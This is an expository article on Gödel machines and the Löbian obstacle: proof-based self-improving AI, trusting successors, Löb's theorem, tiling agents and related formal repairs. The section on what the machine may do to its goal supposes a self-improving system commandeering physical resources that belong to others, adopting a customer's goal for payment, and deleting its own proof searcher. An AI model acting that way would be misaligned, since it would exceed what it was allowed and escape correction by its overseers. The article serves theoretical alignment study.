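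In a language with 10 instructions, a technique that is 12 instructions long has probability 10^(−12), so the search is about 10^12 times slower than running the technique directly. If the technique needs 1,000 steps, it first gets them in phase 50. By the end of that phase the search may have used 2.3 × 10^15 steps, which takes 26 days at a billion steps per second. For a technique 20 instructions long, the same calculation gives nearly 10 million years.

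Schmidhuber notes that older methods of universal search, whose search procedure is fixed, have constant slowdowns that are typically far greater than 10^1000. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher to remove the slowdown if it can prove the rewrite useful, but it has to find the first such proof with the original slow searcher.

A designer can supply useful theorems as extra axioms, and Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which ones to choose. Suppose an eleventh instruction retrieves a theorem that would otherwise take five instructions to derive. The 12-instruction technique then shrinks to 8 instructions, and the constant falls from 10^12 to 11^8, or about 200 million. The searcher can also spend half its time on techniques that begin with the last one that worked. Method 5.1 is optional, since the Global Optimality Theorem holds for any initial searcher.

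Michael Zhang, a PhD student in Toronto, objected that assuming a searcher that can compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He argued that if a Gödel machine would amount to general AI, building one must be as hard as building general AI. But the searcher only has to prove which of two options has higher expected utility, not compute the values. Anyone could also build a Gödel machine with a weak searcher, though it might never change anything. Zhang's objection is much stronger when applied to useful Gödel machines, because the design leaves the hard work of finding proofs to the searcher.

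### Changes with short proofs and changes without

For the faster sorting routine in Example A, suppose the old code takes 1,000 steps per call, the new code takes 500, and installing it takes a million steps. A proof that the change is useful could go like this:

1. For every list, the new routine halts and returns what the old one returned.
2. Each call saves 500 steps.
3. The machine will call the routine more than 2,000 times, so it will save more steps than it spends on installation.
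4. The machine will therefore do the same work as before and finish it sooner.
5. Finishing sooner leads to more reward.

The proof doesn't depend on how many calls the machine will make beyond 2,000, or on what its searcher will eventually find. The faster machine will find the same thing earlier. This avoids the hardest part of the target theorem, which is putting a limit on the value of replacements that haven't been found yet.

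Even here, the last step of the proof, showing that speed is worth having, depends on the environment. Finishing early may gain nothing if another program reads the machine's output at fixed times, and acting early may do damage if the machine controls a motor. The proof is short only when the axioms make this last step easy.

In another of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward, but the machine starts with a general method that needs a very long preparation phase before it can earn any reward. If the axioms describe the lever, the machine can easily find a short proof that it should stop preparing and press the lever.

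In Example B, the retrained network solved 90 of the 150 tasks that only one of the two networks solved. The machine can record this result as a theorem because it can read the result from its own memory. But the target theorem is about reward from future tasks, and the machine can't prove it from theorems about past tasks without axioms that connect past tasks to future ones.

A designer could add such axioms. Suppose they state that all tasks, past and future, are independent draws from the same source, and that before the test, every value from 0% to 100% was equally likely for the retrained network's share of the tasks that only one network solves. A standard formula then gives its expected share after the test as (90 + 1) / (150 + 2), or about 60%. The machine now has a short proof that the retrained network will probably do better. But the axioms are the assumptions of a statistical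 test, and if next month's tasks are different, the retrained network may be worse even though the proof is still valid.

Without strong assumptions of this kind, nobody knows a practical way for the machine to prove that it should install the network, though the claim may be true and even provable. The machine would have to predict how the network will respond to new tasks and work out, from a formal description of the world, how much reward those responses will bring. It would also have to show that installing the network now is better than continuing to train and search.

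### What the machine may do to its goal

Schmidhuber designed the machine to be an optimal problem solver, and nothing in the design makes it safe. In one of his examples, a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years spends 10 of them building faster hardware, using whatever physical resources it finds. The target theorem allows this if it raises expected reward. Using resources that belong to someone else counts against the plan only if the utility function penalizes it.

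Schmidhuber's readers asked whether the machine could switch to a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing. He replied that it couldn't, because it must first prove that the switch is better according to its current utility function, under which imaginary rewards are worth nothing. A proof can still justify a change of goal. Suppose the machine earns reward by selling forecasts, and a customer will pay far more to a machine that adopts the customer's goal. If the payment is worth more under the old goal than everything the machine would lose by no longer pursuing that goal, the machine can prove that it should accept.

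This rule protects the goal the designer wrote, including any mistakes. Similarly, a faulty scoring script can cause a test-based rule to reject a fix to the script.

The machine can also delete its proof searcher if it proves that doing so is useful. This may happen in what Schmidhuber calls "uninteresting environments", where the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action as fast as possible forever. After the deletion, it could not respond if its axioms turned out to be wrong. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases the machine will keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the search.

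### Later changes and faulty hardware

Readers asked Schmidhuber what prevents a later change from being destructive, since the first change may replace the whole acceptance rule. He answered that the machine accepts the first change only if it is provably useful in view of all the later changes it makes possible. Utility in the target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, so a disaster in the distant future lowers the value of making the change now. For the same reason, he says, the machine needs no separate level of reasoning about how to improve the way it improves itself.

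The reply is correct, but the guarantee covers only average reward. Suppose the present software will earn 100 units, and its replacement has a 99% chance of earning 110 and a 1% chance of destroying itself and earning nothing. The replacement's expected reward is 108.9, so it passes the machine's test. Yudkowsky was concerned about repeated small risks of this sort. To rule them out, a designer has to give disasters a low enough utility or make the machine maximise its worst-case reward. The proof must also cover changes that the successor will accept based on its own proofs. This is difficult because of Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

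The description so far assumes that the machine's hardware is perfect. Schmidhuber considers it more realistic to assume that it makes errors. On such a machine "there is no such thing as a certain theorem", only statements that are true with some probability, and the procedure for checking proofs has to allow for this. The standard is therefore probabilistic, although the chance of error can be very small.

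He adds that working with probabilities avoids some contradictions. If the axioms imply that an input will definitely arrive, and the machine records that it did not, the machine could use the contradiction to derive the target theorem for any change. If the axioms give the input a 99.9% probability, its absence need not cause a contradiction.

### Attempts to build one

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no full implementation yet existed. They were working on one at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA and had found the original specification awkward to program. It defined utility as a sum over future time steps, did not make the link between switchbit and switchprog explicit, and did not specify how the machine should store its knowledge of the environment.

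They rewrote the target theorem using continuations, a concept from programming languages. A continuation describes what a program is going to do next, such as "run A, then run C if B is true and D otherwise". In the new version, the machine has to find a state s, a time t and a program switchprog for which

u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run the scheduler})

The scheduler divides time between the solver and the searcher, so running it means continuing without the change. The machine calculates both sides of the comparison with its current utility function, even if switchprog would install another. Otherwise, switchprog could pass the test by installing a function that gives everything a high score.

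Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described two ways to search for the proof that a Gödel machine needs before it changes itself. The machine can start from axioms and derive theorems until one matches the target. Or it can start from a candidate change, such as one produced by compiler optimization techniques, and simulate running with and without the change on a copy of its own state until it can show which is better or runs out of time. Combining the two methods in different ways gives a family of implementations.

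They also argued that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher does little except use a fixed share of the processing time, say half, which a computer twice as fast would make up for. After the first rewrite, the result depends on the utility function, and they warned that a machine with a badly chosen one will tend towards a "poor" program.

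The machine was still unfinished two years later, Bas Steunebrink told Muehlhauser in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had built a platform for it, Sleight, that let running programs inspect and modify themselves and each other. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program could start examining itself at about 50 million points per second. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the platform. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

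Steunebrink was then working on a formal description of the platform so that a program running on it could reason about it, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would cope. Automated reasoning usually assumes that the thing it reasons about does not change, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove claims about running code that includes the prover itself. He was not optimistic that anyone could start such a machine and then just wait for results. He thought developers might have to raise AI systems much as parents raise children, with occasional tests and corrections, and he was also working on a system of that kind.

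Some later systems have kept Gödel's name but dropped the requirement for proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test scores, and Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine relies on statistical tests. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a coding agent from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. Its developers report that it did better than earlier self-improving agents on programming problems in several languages and used two to six times less computing. The Decoder called it a step towards a true Gödel machine, but not yet one.

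*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-improvement procedure for language models and argues that it is equivalent to the original Gödel machine and inherits its optimality theorem. The optimality theorem still applies only to changes that the system makes after a valid proof of the target theorem, so for a change like Example B, someone would still have to find that proof.

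## Why a system cannot simply trust a successor that reasons as it does

If a Gödel machine replaces itself with another Gödel machine, the new one will base its decisions on proofs that nobody has found yet. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that a system cannot justify accepting a successor with the same axioms by arguing that the successor acts only on proofs and that whatever it proves is true. They named the difficulty after Löb's theorem, which explains it.

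### Approving a successor without predicting it

The incumbent cannot practically work out and check every action the successor might take, because those actions depend on future inputs, and just thirty yes-or-no inputs have about a billion possible combinations.

A more basic problem arises when the successor is meant to be more capable. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, and so would not need it. MIRI calls this limit on prediction the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

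The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers did not know which moves it would play against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They did know how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether someone could predict the moves by doing all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle someone could, but they would just be running the program slowly. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who examined one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of play.

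The incumbent must therefore prove a general claim, such as "every action the successor takes will achieve the goal", without listing the actions. Arbital expresses this as a rule that the successor's inputs, internal states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, such as "for every" and "there exists".

### The step that fails

Suppose the incumbent and the successor have the same goal and use the same formal system, T. Each takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action will achieve the goal. Write Acts(b) for "the successor takes action b" and Works(b) for "action b achieves the goal". The notation □φ means that a proof of φ exists in T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's derivation then goes like this:

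1. For every action b, Acts(b) → □Works(b). The incumbent can prove this by reading the successor's code, which allows an action only after a proof has passed the check.
2. For every action b, □Works(b) → Works(b). If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does.
3. For every action b, Acts(b) → Works(b). This follows from lines 1 and 2, and it is the general claim that the incumbent needs.

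The argument fails at line 2. Line 1 is an ordinary fact about a program, but line 2 is the claim that T is sound, at least for statements about which actions work. The incumbent's builders may well believe this, since they chose T, but the incumbent accepts only what it can prove in T, and it cannot prove line 2 in T.

Having a proof is different from knowing that one exists. If the incumbent has itself proved Works(b), the proof ends with Works(b), and the incumbent can act on it. If it knows only that the successor has a proof, it has □Works(b) and needs line 2 to infer Works(b).

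*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems. The assistant uses the machine's own formal system and reports that it has proved a certain sentence. The machine can't act on the report until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed. Such checking is only a nuisance when the assistant has finished its work, but it is no help with a successor, because the machine has to decide whether to trust the successor before the successor has found any proofs.

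The three-line argument has a gap, since a successor that never acts would also satisfy line 3. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) closed it by giving each version a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component may suggest another action, with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid.

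A designer who believes what T proves can see that this agent does at least as well as its default, because it either takes the default action or has a proof that its action is at least as good. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to accept a similar successor by the same reasoning. They showed that it could if T proved its own soundness, given suitable facts about the environment and the new default action. If T does not prove its own soundness, the proof fails. Their model also treats leaving the code unchanged as building an identical successor, so the agent cannot use this argument to justify that choice either.

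### Löb's theorem

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), one proof system trusts another about a statement φ if it can prove "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true". The incumbent needs T to trust itself in this sense. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is possible only in cases where the trust is unnecessary:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the modest claim "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if T can prove the conjecture itself.

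The theorem holds for the usual formal systems that include arithmetic. Its proof uses three facts about □:

- D1: If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. T can reproduce the mechanical check of the proof.
- D2: T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Given a proof of "if φ then χ" and a proof of φ, one can join them to get a proof of χ.
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ. This is D1 carried out inside T.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods guarantee that, for any φ, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". (The result of Moser and colleagues depends on a similar construction for programs, Kleene's recursion theorem.)

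Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). This is how ψ was chosen.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, so by D1 it proves that this half is provable.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). This applies D2 to line 2. If ψ is provable, so is "if ψ is provable, then φ".
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). This applies D2 again, to the right-hand side of line 3.
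5. □ψ → □□ψ. This is D3.
6. □ψ → □φ. Lines 4 and 5 together give this. If ψ has a proof, then φ has one too.
7. □φ → φ. This is the assumption that T trusts itself about φ.
8. □ψ → φ. This joins lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so T also proves the left-hand side.
10. □ψ. This applies D1 to line 9.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

The proof works for any sentence φ, true or false. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a computer-checked version of the theorem.

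Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 is not 1, this is equivalent to T never proving 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this sentence, then T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

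A designer cannot safely supply the missing step by adding an axiom that everything the system proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can write down such a system. But it proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and every change has a valid proof under an acceptance rule based on it.

Restricting the axiom to claims about which actions work does not help either, because by Löb's theorem the system then proves that every action achieves the goal. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, it proves that every action is at least as good as the new default, which would make the default the worst possible choice.

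### Smaller amounts of trust

Another possible repair changes the acceptance rule and keeps the axioms. Weaver considers a machine that may act on a proof of □φ wherever it may act on a proof of φ. This lets the machine use the assistant's report. The rule also helps when the machine can prove that a proof exists but the proof is too long to write out.

The machine can still get stuck. Suppose it proves "either φ, or T proves φ". Proving either half would permit the action, but the machine may not be able to prove either one separately. The new rule also doesn't help the incumbent accept a successor. The incumbent knows that the successor will have a proof for whatever it does, but doesn't know of any particular action that is provably good. It still needs line 2 of the three-line argument to draw a conclusion from what it knows.

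Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether T could have a weaker property. Whenever T proves "for every number n, T proves φ(n)", could it also prove "for every number n, φ(n)"? Weaver showed that no consistent system of the relevant kind can. Number all the possible proofs, and let φ(n) be the claim that proof number n is not a proof of 0 = 1. For each n, there are two cases:

- If proof n is not a proof of 0 = 1, T can verify this by a finite computation, so T proves φ(n).
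- If it is a proof of 0 = 1, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n).

This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that, for every n, T proves φ(n). If T could also prove that φ(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

*Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a related limit. An idealised machine that knows only truths and can reason about arithmetic and about itself cannot know both its own code and that it is truthful. This matters for self-modification because a system would find it hard to modify itself without knowing its code.

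### Each successor trusts less

A formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound. The simplest way to use this is to build a sequence of increasingly strong systems, an approach Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds to these axioms the statement that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same statement about T₁, and so on.

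An incumbent that uses T₇ can now complete the three-line argument for a successor that uses T₆. That successor can accept one that uses T₅. After seven changes the system uses T₀ and cannot justify another change this way, even an obviously safe one. Fallenstein and Soares did not find this "particularly satisfactory".

Starting with a stronger system does not remove the limit. Let T_ω be the system that contains the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the other numbered systems. T_ω proves that each numbered system is sound, but by Löb's theorem it cannot prove its own soundness. The incumbent therefore has to choose a successor with a particular number, perhaps T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which leaves room for at most a million more successors. If the designer adds an axiom stating that T_ω is sound, the resulting system, T_ω₊₁, gains only one extra succession before it reaches the numbered systems. The labels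 ω and ω + 1 are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones. Infinitely many ordinals lie below ω, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

A designer can still make the ladder long enough for any planned number of changes, so the limit is less of a practical barrier than it first appears. If a system makes one decision a second and uses up a step each time, a billion steps last about 32 years, and choosing a larger number is easy. But each successor can prove less than the one before it, and the system will eventually refuse good changes even though nothing has gone wrong.

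Goodstein sequences show that the lost strength is real. To make one, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then rewrite the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps has about 121 million digits.

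The logician Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces the changing base with ω, which turns the sequence into a shrinking sequence of ordinals. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove Goodstein's result.

Suppose the ladder starts from Peano arithmetic instead of ZFC. Then T₀ can prove, for any given starting number, that the sequence reaches 0. It can also prove that it has such a proof for every starting number. But only T₁, which states that T₀ is sound, can prove that every sequence reaches 0. An incumbent using T₁ could therefore prove that a program computing these sequences always halts, while its successor using T₀ could not. The successor would miss any later improvement whose value depended on that program halting.

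ZFC proves Goodstein's result, so a ladder with ZFC at the bottom does not lose it. The system does lose claims such as "ZFC is consistent" on the way down. Engineers rarely need such claims for ordinary software, but a system needs them if it has to judge other systems that reason with ZFC.

### A puzzle to start from

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the obstacle as a well-defined puzzle and a starting point for work on self-modification. They did not claim that it would stop anyone from building a self-improving AI. MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but considered proof the best available model of how an agent could reason about a successor in general terms.

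Fallenstein and Soares accepted that agents that rely on logic are unrealistic, but gave two reasons for studying them. The first is that a self-improving AI will probably use logic when it needs very high confidence in a property of its next version's source code. The second, which is more open to dispute, is that they expected similar problems in systems that do not use formal proof. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

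The obstacle also does not affect most everyday verification. Engineers can prove that a particular program meets a particular specification without proving that their own axioms are sound. The difficulty arises when the program will act on whatever it proves, and the proof of its safety has to cover all those future actions at once.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* extends the problem to people who build AI systems. On this view, a person could fully trust only a machine whose reasoning system is weaker than their own. The theorem supports this only for a person whose beliefs are exactly the theorems of one formal system. Mathematicians who use ZFC usually also believe that it is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent.

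### Whether the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber answered worries about later changes by saying that the machine takes them all into account before it makes the first one. Fallenstein and Soares argue that Löb's theorem makes this hard. They treat a Gödel machine as one of their own agents whose default action is to continue as a Gödel machine, and find two difficulties.

The first problem arises when the replacement is another Gödel machine that uses the same formal system. The current machine cannot prove that system consistent, so it cannot rule out that the replacement will find a "proof" of something false and use it to make a disastrous change. The current machine could accept only replacements that use weaker systems, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

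The second difficulty is that, to prove the target theorem, the machine has to prove an upper limit on what it would earn by not switching. Suppose a replacement would earn 110 units and the present software would normally earn 100. If the axioms contradict each other, the present searcher could find a faulty proof in favour of any program, including, by luck, the best possible one, which might earn 1,000. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule out this accident or prove that switching is better.

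In the forum discussion *AI reflection problem*, one participant noted that a Gödel machine evaluates a replacement for its whole source code, not for its proof checker alone. It therefore does not need to establish separately that a new proof checker is trustworthy. But when the replacement will also act on proofs, its utility depends on whether those proofs lead to good actions, so the machine must still assess the proof checker's trustworthiness as part of the utility calculation.

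Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem still holds, but the obstacle means that it applies to fewer changes. The system therefore misses more improvements, but it does not wrongly accept any more changes.

Some changes seem to avoid both difficulties. Suppose only the solver uses the faster sorting routine in Example A, and the proof searcher keeps to its old schedule. If the old and new software would then make the same later rewrites at the same times, those rewrites cancel out of the comparison, whether they are good or bad. The machine has to prove only that the solver earns more in the meantime, which does not require a proof that its axioms are consistent.

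If the routine also speeds up the searcher, the machine will make its next rewrite sooner, which helps only if that rewrite is good. The short proof for Example A assumed that finishing sooner leads to more reward. Here that assumption depends on whether the proofs the searcher will find are sound, and the machine cannot prove from its own axioms that they are.

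## Getting past the obstacle with logic, and what each method costs

Since 2013, researchers have looked for a kind of trust that Löb's theorem permits and that is still enough to approve a successor.

### Two repairs that fail

Let T be Peano arithmetic, and write Works(b) for "action b achieves the goal", as before. One way to help a machine that can prove only "either b works, or T proves that b works" is a condition that refers to itself:

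OK(b) ↔ Works(b) or □OK(b)

An action is OK if it works or if T proves that it is OK. The incumbent takes any action it can prove OK. The hope is that, however many layers of proof there are, the last one must show that the action works.

But T can prove □OK(b) → OK(b) directly from the definition. By Löb's theorem, T then proves OK(b). The argument is the same for every b, so the rule approves every action, including one that destroys the machine. Logicians call a sentence equivalent to its own provability a Henkin sentence. Löb discovered his theorem while solving a problem Leon Henkin had posed about such sentences.

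Another method gives each version its own system. U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on all contain the axioms of T, and each Uₙ also has the axiom "if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. No system directly asserts its own soundness, and because the indices increase, there is always another successor.

Unfortunately, all these systems are inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "every Uₙ is inconsistent", and reason as follows:

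1. Suppose T proves C. Each Uₙ contains T, so each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Each Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, from its trust axiom for 0 = 1.
3. Each Uₙ therefore proves a contradiction, so C is true.

T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem it proves C, and since T proves only truths, C is true.

### A tower with a guard

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the tower by making each trust axiom conditional. Let ψ(n) be "the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The axioms of Uₙ are those of T and, for every φ,

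ψ(n) → (if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ)

A computer can check any single ψ(n) by decoding n and reading the result. If ZF is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, every check succeeds. Each Uₙ can then prove its own guard and trust Uₙ₊₁, so the sequence of successors never ends. But T cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would prove ZF consistent. T therefore cannot establish step 2 of the argument above for every level.

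The proof that U₀ is consistent uses a slightly stronger system, T⁺, which adds to T a definition of truth for arithmetic:

1. Suppose U₀ proves a contradiction. Find the first false line in the proof. The axioms of T are true and the inference rules preserve truth, so this line must be one of the guarded axioms.
2. That axiom can be false only if ψ(0) is true and U₁ proves some false sentence.
3. The same reasoning applies to the proof in U₁, so ψ(1) is true and U₂ proves something false. Continuing in this way, ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.
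4. T⁺ can follow steps 1 to 3. If U₀ really were inconsistent, T⁺ could also check the contradiction and conclude that ZF is consistent.
5. ZF proves everything about arithmetic that T⁺ proves. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible if it is consistent.

So if ZF is consistent, U₀ is too. The price is that every system in the tower proves that ZF is *inconsistent*. To see why, let D be the sentence "every Uₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose T proves D. There are two cases:

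- If ZF is inconsistent, each Uₙ can prove this by checking the contradiction.
- If ZF is consistent, each Uₙ proves its guard and trusts Uₙ₊₁. Because Uₙ contains T, it also proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent. It therefore proves ZF inconsistent itself.

D is true in both cases. T can follow this argument, so it proves □D → D, and Löb's theorem gives it D.

U₀ therefore proves, for each number separately, that the number does not encode a contradiction in ZF, but it also proves that some number does. These claims cannot both be true of the ordinary whole numbers, only of a "nonstandard model", a number system with extra elements larger than all of them.

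Choosing a less important system than ZF for the guard does not help. If the guard is about contradictions in T, the same argument shows that U₀ proves T inconsistent. But U₀ trusts U₁, which contains T, so it also proves T consistent. U₀ is therefore inconsistent, and the tower fails.

The problem extends beyond this construction. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if every system in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of the systems have only nonstandard models.

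### A counter of unknown size

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses one system for the incumbent and all its successors. The system, T_κ, adds to T a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. For every sentence φ it has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1])

Here □ means provability in T_κ, and φ[κ−1] is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, if κ is positive and T_κ proves that a robot will be safe for κ steps, then the robot will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Trusting a proof in this way reduces κ by one each time.

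The axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers whatever value κ has, as an induction shows:

- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms hold trivially.
- Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Every theorem φ of T_κ is then true when κ is n. If we now set κ to n + 1, φ[κ−1] makes the claim that φ made when κ was n, so it is true. The new axioms therefore also hold when κ is n + 1.

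T_κ avoids Löb's theorem because it cannot prove that κ is positive. Its axiom for 0 = 1 implies only that T_κ is consistent if κ > 0.

Suppose the incumbent must prove that building a successor leads to κ steps without damage. The successor will act only on a proof in T_κ that its action leads to κ steps without damage. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the incumbent can conclude that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps, and the incumbent's own harmless step brings the total to κ. The successor can approve the next version in the same way, so no version has to use a weaker system.

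The drawback is that T_κ cannot prove how large κ is. We can prove from outside the system that the chain is safe for any number of steps, because κ can be as large as we like, but within T_κ the guarantee might end soon. Suppose one candidate earns 2 units per step for κ steps, while another earns 1 million units once. T_κ cannot prove which is better, because it cannot prove whether κ is above 500,000. It is also unclear what κ should mean for a real agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both constructions as technical results, not as designs for a real agent.

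The *Tiling Agents* index page on the online forum LessWrong lists a May 2014 attempt by a contributor called Squark to replace the whole number κ with infinite ordinals. This would have let an agent prove that its line of successors never ends, but Squark later found an error in the construction.

### The button that nobody presses

Escaping Löb's theorem is not enough, because an agent that trusts its successors too freely can put off a task forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

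1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have a proof that it will still get pressed later.
3. Either way, the button will get pressed, so I may wait.

Every version relies on the next one to press the button, so none of them ever does. This is the procrastination paradox.

An agent that uses plain ZFC does press the button, because it cannot prove that its later self's proofs are sound and so cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox. Any method that removes the obstacle has to prevent the paradox in some other way.

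The guarded tower does not prevent it, since U₀ trusts U₁ enough to leave the button to it. A consistent system can also wrongly accept a candidate on the basis of a valid proof. Suppose a candidate plans to search for a contradiction in ZF and press the button when it finds one. U₀ proves that a contradiction exists, concludes that the search will end and the button will be pressed, and accepts the candidate. But if ZF is consistent, the search runs forever and the button is never pressed.

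An agent using T_κ does better. It can prove that waiting works if κ > 0, but it cannot prove that κ > 0, so it has to press the button. More generally, any theorem of T_κ that does not mention κ is true of the ordinary whole numbers, so if T_κ proved that the button would eventually be pressed, it would be.

### Goals whose failure shows at a definite time

The button causes trouble because, however long the agent has waited, it might still press the button later, so it never definitively fails. A goal such as "the AI never destroys the world" is different because any failure happens at a definite time.

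Fallenstein and Soares cite a result of Fallenstein's that there is an infinite sequence of systems, each of which proves only truths and proves that the next is sound for claims of a restricted form. These claims have the form "X holds at every time t", where a computer can check X for any particular t. If such a claim is false, a finite calculation shows it. A system that proved the false claim could also carry out that calculation, so it would be inconsistent. Trusting a successor's proofs of these claims therefore requires only that the successor's system be consistent. "Someone will press the button" does not have this form, so an agent cannot use this limited trust to justify waiting.

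Discounting future reward puts many other goals in the right form. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the first step has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Everything after the tenth step is worth at most 1/1,024. If one plan is worse than another, adding up enough early steps will show it, because the later steps cannot make up the difference. Fallenstein and Soares restate the target theorem, that a proposed action is at least as good as the default, as a statement about all such finite sums. Their agent can then justify an unlimited series of rewrites of itself without weakening its system.

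The method needs computable rewards and weights, and a goal that either discounts the future or concerns failures at definite times. Discounting is dangerous because the agent may accept a disastrous later loss for a tiny immediate gain. With the weights above, a change that destroys everything after step 40 reduces the total value by less than one part in a trillion.

*A simple model of the loebstacle* contrasts the descending chain of systems in Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean reflection* report with a model in which every agent uses Peano arithmetic. These agents search for proofs in a known order, take the first option that passes, and have to gain self-trust through what the paper calls "Löbian shortcuts".

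A simplified case shows how such a shortcut can work. Suppose continuing is always possible, and every agent first searches for a proof of φ, "every agent will continue", and continues if it finds one. If a proof exists, every agent finds it and continues, so φ is true. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □φ → φ. Löb's theorem then helps the agents by guaranteeing that a proof of φ exists. But the current agent has to know exactly what its successors will search for first, which is hard to arrange when they are smarter than it is. *A simple model of the loebstacle* also shows that self-trust can fail, depending on which options the agents consider first.

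### Assertible instead of true

Weaver replaces the claim that whatever the system proves is true with a weaker one. He calls a sentence assertible if a perfect rational justification for it exists. Write A(φ) for "φ is assertible". His main axioms include:

- φ → A(φ), because anyone with a proof of φ can recognise it as a proof.
- If A(φ → χ) and A(φ), then A(χ).
- A(φ or χ) holds exactly when A(φ) or A(χ) does.
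- A(φ(n)) holds for every n exactly when A("φ(n) for every n") does.

One more axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible. The system can now prove that whatever it proves is assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each inference from assertible lines yields an assertible line. It even proves that its own consistency is assertible.

This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because Weaver leaves out the axiom A(φ) → φ. The system cannot go from "my consistency is assertible" to "I am consistent". Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, shows why the missing axiom would be fatal. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible":

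1. By the missing axiom, if L is assertible, then L is true, which means that L is not assertible.
2. So L is not assertible.
3. This is exactly what L claims, so we have proved L.
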